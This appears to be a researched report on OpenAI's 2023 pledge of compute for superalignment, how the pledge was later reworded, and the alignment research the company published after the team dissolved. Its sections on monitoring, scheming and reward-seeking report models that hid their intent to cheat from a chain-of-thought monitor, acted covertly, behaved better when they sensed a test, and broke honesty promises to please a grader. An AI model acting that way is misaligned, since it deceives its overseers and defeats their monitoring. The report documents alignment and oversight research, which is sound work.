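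These percentages are rough estimates because OpenAI's published capacity is not for July 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* dates the 0.2 gigawatts to the end of that year. OpenAI had probably grown by then, and a smaller July figure would make the later shares smaller still. But "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the shares larger.

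As OpenAI grew, compute delivered later also took up a smaller share of its total. In the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the end, the 17 percentage points for the final year come to about 0.034 gigawatts, or less than 2% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. The same amount would have been 17% of the total in 2023. Anyone who understood the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, present and future, would have expected 0.38 gigawatts by 2025, nearly ten times the fixed amount.

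### From superintelligence to safety in general

In a letter to Altman dated July 22, 2024, published by the US Senate (2024), Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety." They cited the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their paraphrase did not mention superintelligence or say that the 20 percent applied to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also asked what steps OpenAI was taking to keep the promise or, if it did not intend to keep it, what the actual percentage was.

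Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied about a week later that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. On August 1, four days before Schulman resigned, Altman posted that "as we said last july," OpenAI would give at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

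The company had described its promise slightly differently the previous July. At the top of its announcement of the Superalignment team, OpenAI dedicated the compute "to this effort," meaning the control of AI much smarter than people. Kwon had a fair point about the team, because OpenAI had expected many others to contribute, and a group elsewhere in the company could have used some of the compute for superintelligence alignment without breaking the promise.

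The change of purpose is harder to defend. Leike and Sutskever had explicitly distinguished their problem from the safety of current models, and "safety efforts" covers both. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count compute spent on testing a new version of ChatGPT for dangerous capabilities, or on filtering harmful requests, toward the pledge, though it would have had to do much of that work anyway to release its products. OpenAI could therefore meet the restated pledge in full without running any experiments on superintelligence. Kwon's "multi-year period" was also looser than the original four years.

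Altman has since broadened the category further. He told the New Yorker, in remarks that Tech Brew quoted in 2026, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

A different 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the processing power needed to run those models. This overhead applied only to certain activities and does not indicate what share of OpenAI's total compute went to alignment research. It does show that the company was willing to use substantial computing power for safety measures once its models had caused trouble outside its own systems.

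The same post contains a small sign that alignment researchers had higher priority for OpenAI's computing power than they did when Leike worked there. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused much of its research computing and was moving it, job by job, into more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first. It also promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure.

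## What alignment research OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after it dissolved the Superalignment team, including some on questions the team had been working on. The papers show what people at the company studied, but rarely how many researchers or chips the company assigned to a project, how the project ranked against others, or whether the results changed a released model. They can therefore confirm that the work continued, but not that it continued at the scale OpenAI promised in 2023.

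It is fairest to compare the later research with the 2023 plan, which covered scalable oversight, generalization, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and adversarial testing. OpenAI wrote that its priorities would "evolve substantially" and that it would probably add new research areas, so a change of topic alone does not break the promise.

### The weak-to-strong baseline

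In December 2023, when it was at full strength, the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study of whether a weak supervisor can bring out everything a stronger model knows. A small model stood in for the human supervisors and a large one for the superintelligence.

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
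2. They fine-tuned the large model on those imperfect labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% when each is trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. Recovering none of the gap would mean that it did no better than the small model.

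On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The large models did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. That task matters most for alignment because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that the technique would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

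They easily improved some of the results. On the language tasks, they changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked on every task, and the researchers listed ways in which their setup was too easy. For example, a superhuman model would probably be good at imitating human mistakes, while GPT-4 may have had trouble imitating a small model's. They called improving the setup a key priority, but none of OpenAI's later papers discussed below does this, so none is a direct sequel.

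### Work finished after the team was gone

In June and July 2024, OpenAI published three papers from the former Superalignment team's research program. In the first, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to extract 16 million features from GPT-4. The second described CriticGPT, a model that finds errors in code. In the third, on prover-verifier games, researchers trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check.

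CriticGPT is a straightforward example of scalable oversight, aimed at bugs in ChatGPT's code that paid reviewers missed. The researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had just found it. They trained a version of GPT-4 to review code using these known errors and human ratings of critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It caught more bugs than the paid reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

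Jan Leike is an author of all three papers, and Ilya Sutskever is an author of the one on GPT-4's features. Leike resigned about six weeks before the CriticGPT paper came out, but the project almost certainly began while he was there, because it needed contractors to tamper with code, people to compare critiques and several rounds of training. The three papers therefore show OpenAI letting researchers complete the old team's work. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, given Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about a "chilling effect" on publishing, but releasing finished results is easy for a company, and continuing the program required starting new projects.

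### Reading a model's reasoning

Many of the new projects that followed relied on models that write out their reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to produce a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before it answers. A supervisor who can read that reasoning may catch a model planning to cheat even when the final answer looks fine.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, uses a model's reasoning to teach it safety rules. Researchers show the model the written rules and have it reason about them before answering a request. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the same kind of reasoning from memory. Finally, another AI model that can see the rules grades the answers. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, so this research clearly did influence releases. But its main purpose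 was to get current models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, not to align superintelligence.

A March 2025 paper on monitoring comes closer to that problem. Bowen Baker, who had worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, and others at OpenAI found that GPT-4o could read a stronger reasoning model's chain of thought and detect when that model was cheating. As in the earlier experiments, a weak model supervises a stronger one, but here it acts as a monitor instead of supplying training labels. The researchers also found that when they penalized the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it could learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating.

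In December 2025, OpenAI published research on confessions, another way for a model's supervisors to get information from it that they may lack. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not lower the reward for the answer. In tests on a version of GPT-5, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

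In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking how its models generalize, and wrote that the company was also still pursuing confessions. OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's reasoning from users largely to protect this kind of monitoring, because a visible chain of thought would come under pressure to look good.

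But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also reported that the company could rely less and less on the method, its main candidate for supervising models that overtake people. He said newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

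### Testing for hidden motives

The 2023 plan called for stress tests on deliberately misaligned models. The closest later work came mostly from a partnership with Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organization.

In September 2025, researchers from the two organizations published a paper on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. They wrote rules against covert deception, used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 model to reason about them, and tested it in situations it had not trained on. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested, which made it behave better.

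*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, investigates the source of that awareness. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later training did not reliably fix the problem. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of capabilities training and release, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had become honest for good reasons or had learned not to write such thoughts down.

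Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way around part of this difficulty. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects the grader, the automated system that scores its training, to reward. The two motives usually produce the same behavior, so the researchers set them against each other:

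1. They took saved copies of o3 from early and late in its capability training, with no safety training.
2. They wrote documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a matching set saying the reverse.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of each saved model on each set. They did not put the claims in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.
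4. They gave every copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest, and counted the broken promises.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on the grader preferences it inferred. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on an OpenAI open-weight model known to cheat because researchers had trained it to. That model shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The 2023 plan described almost exactly this check, and the study used copies of o3 that only OpenAI could have supplied.

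The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so this casts more doubt on how general the result is than on the original measurements.

Work on the causes continued in December 2026 with Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Only one of its seven authors was at OpenAI, while four were at Apollo, one was at Anthropic, and one was at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Apollo said the wider research agenda was that of its own authors and not necessarily that of the other institutions. It would therefore be a stretch to call the paper an OpenAI program.

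Outside partners make the findings more credible, since OpenAI benefits from favorable results about its own models. Their involvement also makes it harder to judge how much of this research the company could sustain alone.

### How good and bad behavior spread

In most of OpenAI's later research on generalization, researchers train a model in one area and see how it behaves in others, rather than weakening the supervisor as in the weak-to-strong paper.

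In early 2025, researchers outside OpenAI described emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can start deceiving people or giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features inside the model that corresponded to a harmful persona and helped control the effect. The 2024 paper on GPT-4's features used the same technique, and Tom Dupré la Tour was an author of both papers. There is therefore a good case that interpretability work was still continuing a year after the team ended.

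In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behavior could spread in the same way. They picked fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They then trained two models from the same starting point with equal compute, one on ordinary training data only and the other on 95% ordinary data and 5% new conversations.

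On new conversations testing the traits, the ordinary model scored 0.406 and the other scored 0.607. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 of them and significantly worse on three. In another experiment, the researchers took the 5% from health conversations alone, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on code.

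In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open-weight OpenAI model but got much weaker results on other models. They suspected that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Everyone who wrote the original paper worked at OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems rather than a dedicated alignment team. Spreading the work across the company was supposed to produce research like this. But the method still needs a grader that can recognize a good answer, and the Superalignment team expected to run out of such graders.

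### A blog for unfinished work

OpenAI opened its Alignment Research blog in December 2025. The post *Hello World* compared the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. It also repeated the May 2024 argument, saying that the company had dedicated alignment and safety teams but the research was "the shared work of many teams."

In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a researcher who had joined the Alignment team in January 2025 wrote that they had found more safety research than expected, but that much of it had no suitable place to be published, often because it was too short or informal for the main company blog. If so, OpenAI's publications before the end of 2025 understate how much safety research it was doing, and a rise in posts afterwards may only mean that publishing had become easier.

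Published work is also a poor guide to priorities because much of what OpenAI calls safety lies outside alignment. Of the nine newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page as of November 9, 2026, one was about detecting misaligned models. Others covered protections for teenagers, influence operations and access to models. OpenAI's undated job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes a fast-moving team whose priorities change with evidence, risks and "organizational needs." Such a team can respond quickly to a new danger, but a four-year research program needs some protection from shifts in what the organization wants.

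### What became of the weak-to-strong authors

Seven of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Wu. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April, before it dissolved the team.

At least three of the other five later wrote alignment papers at the company. Leo Gao co-wrote the monitoring paper with Baker, and in November 2025 the two published work on training models with far fewer internal connections, so that people can trace how the models reach an answer.

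| Author | Alignment papers at OpenAI after May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Bowen Baker | Monitoring chains of thought (2025); models with fewer connections (2025) |
| Leo Gao | GPT-4's features (2024); monitoring chains of thought (2025); models with fewer connections (2025) |
| Manas Joglekar | Deliberative alignment (2024); confessions (2025) |
| Yining Chen | Prover-verifier games (2024) |
| Adrien Ecoffet | None of the papers discussed here |

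Gao led the work on models with fewer connections, and Joglekar was the first author of the confessions paper, so former members of the team were directing new research a year and a half after it ended. Nitishinskaya, who was not one of the twelve, also worked in both periods, as an author of the CriticGPT paper and the 2026 work on reward-seeking. Their continued work supports OpenAI's statement that it would integrate the team's members into its other research. But more than half of the paper's authors left the company, and those who stayed moved on from the question they had studied together.

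### The automated researcher and the 2027 deadline

OpenAI wanted an AI system to do alignment research even before it formed the Superalignment team. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. The 2023 plan set no date for the automated alignment researcher but relied on it to help meet the July 2027 deadline, so OpenAI would have needed it well before then.

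OpenAI kept the goal in a broader form. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI wrote that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

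The word "also" marks a change from 2023, because the system planned for 2028 is meant to advance deep learning as well as alignment. If it speeds up both equally, alignment will not catch up with deep learning. Pachocki wrote that he felt urgency about automated alignment research, and he listed working on alignment with the automated researcher among OpenAI's three top priorities. But the progress OpenAI reported in September was in research generally. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, and the company did not say how much of that went to alignment. Over the previous six months, people had still needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

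Neither September statement mentions the July 2027 deadline. March 2028 is eight months after it, so a solution by the deadline would have to come from people and less capable AI systems, or from an automated researcher that arrives early. OpenAI did not predict either outcome. It wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully drives its own improvement, and Pachocki judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.
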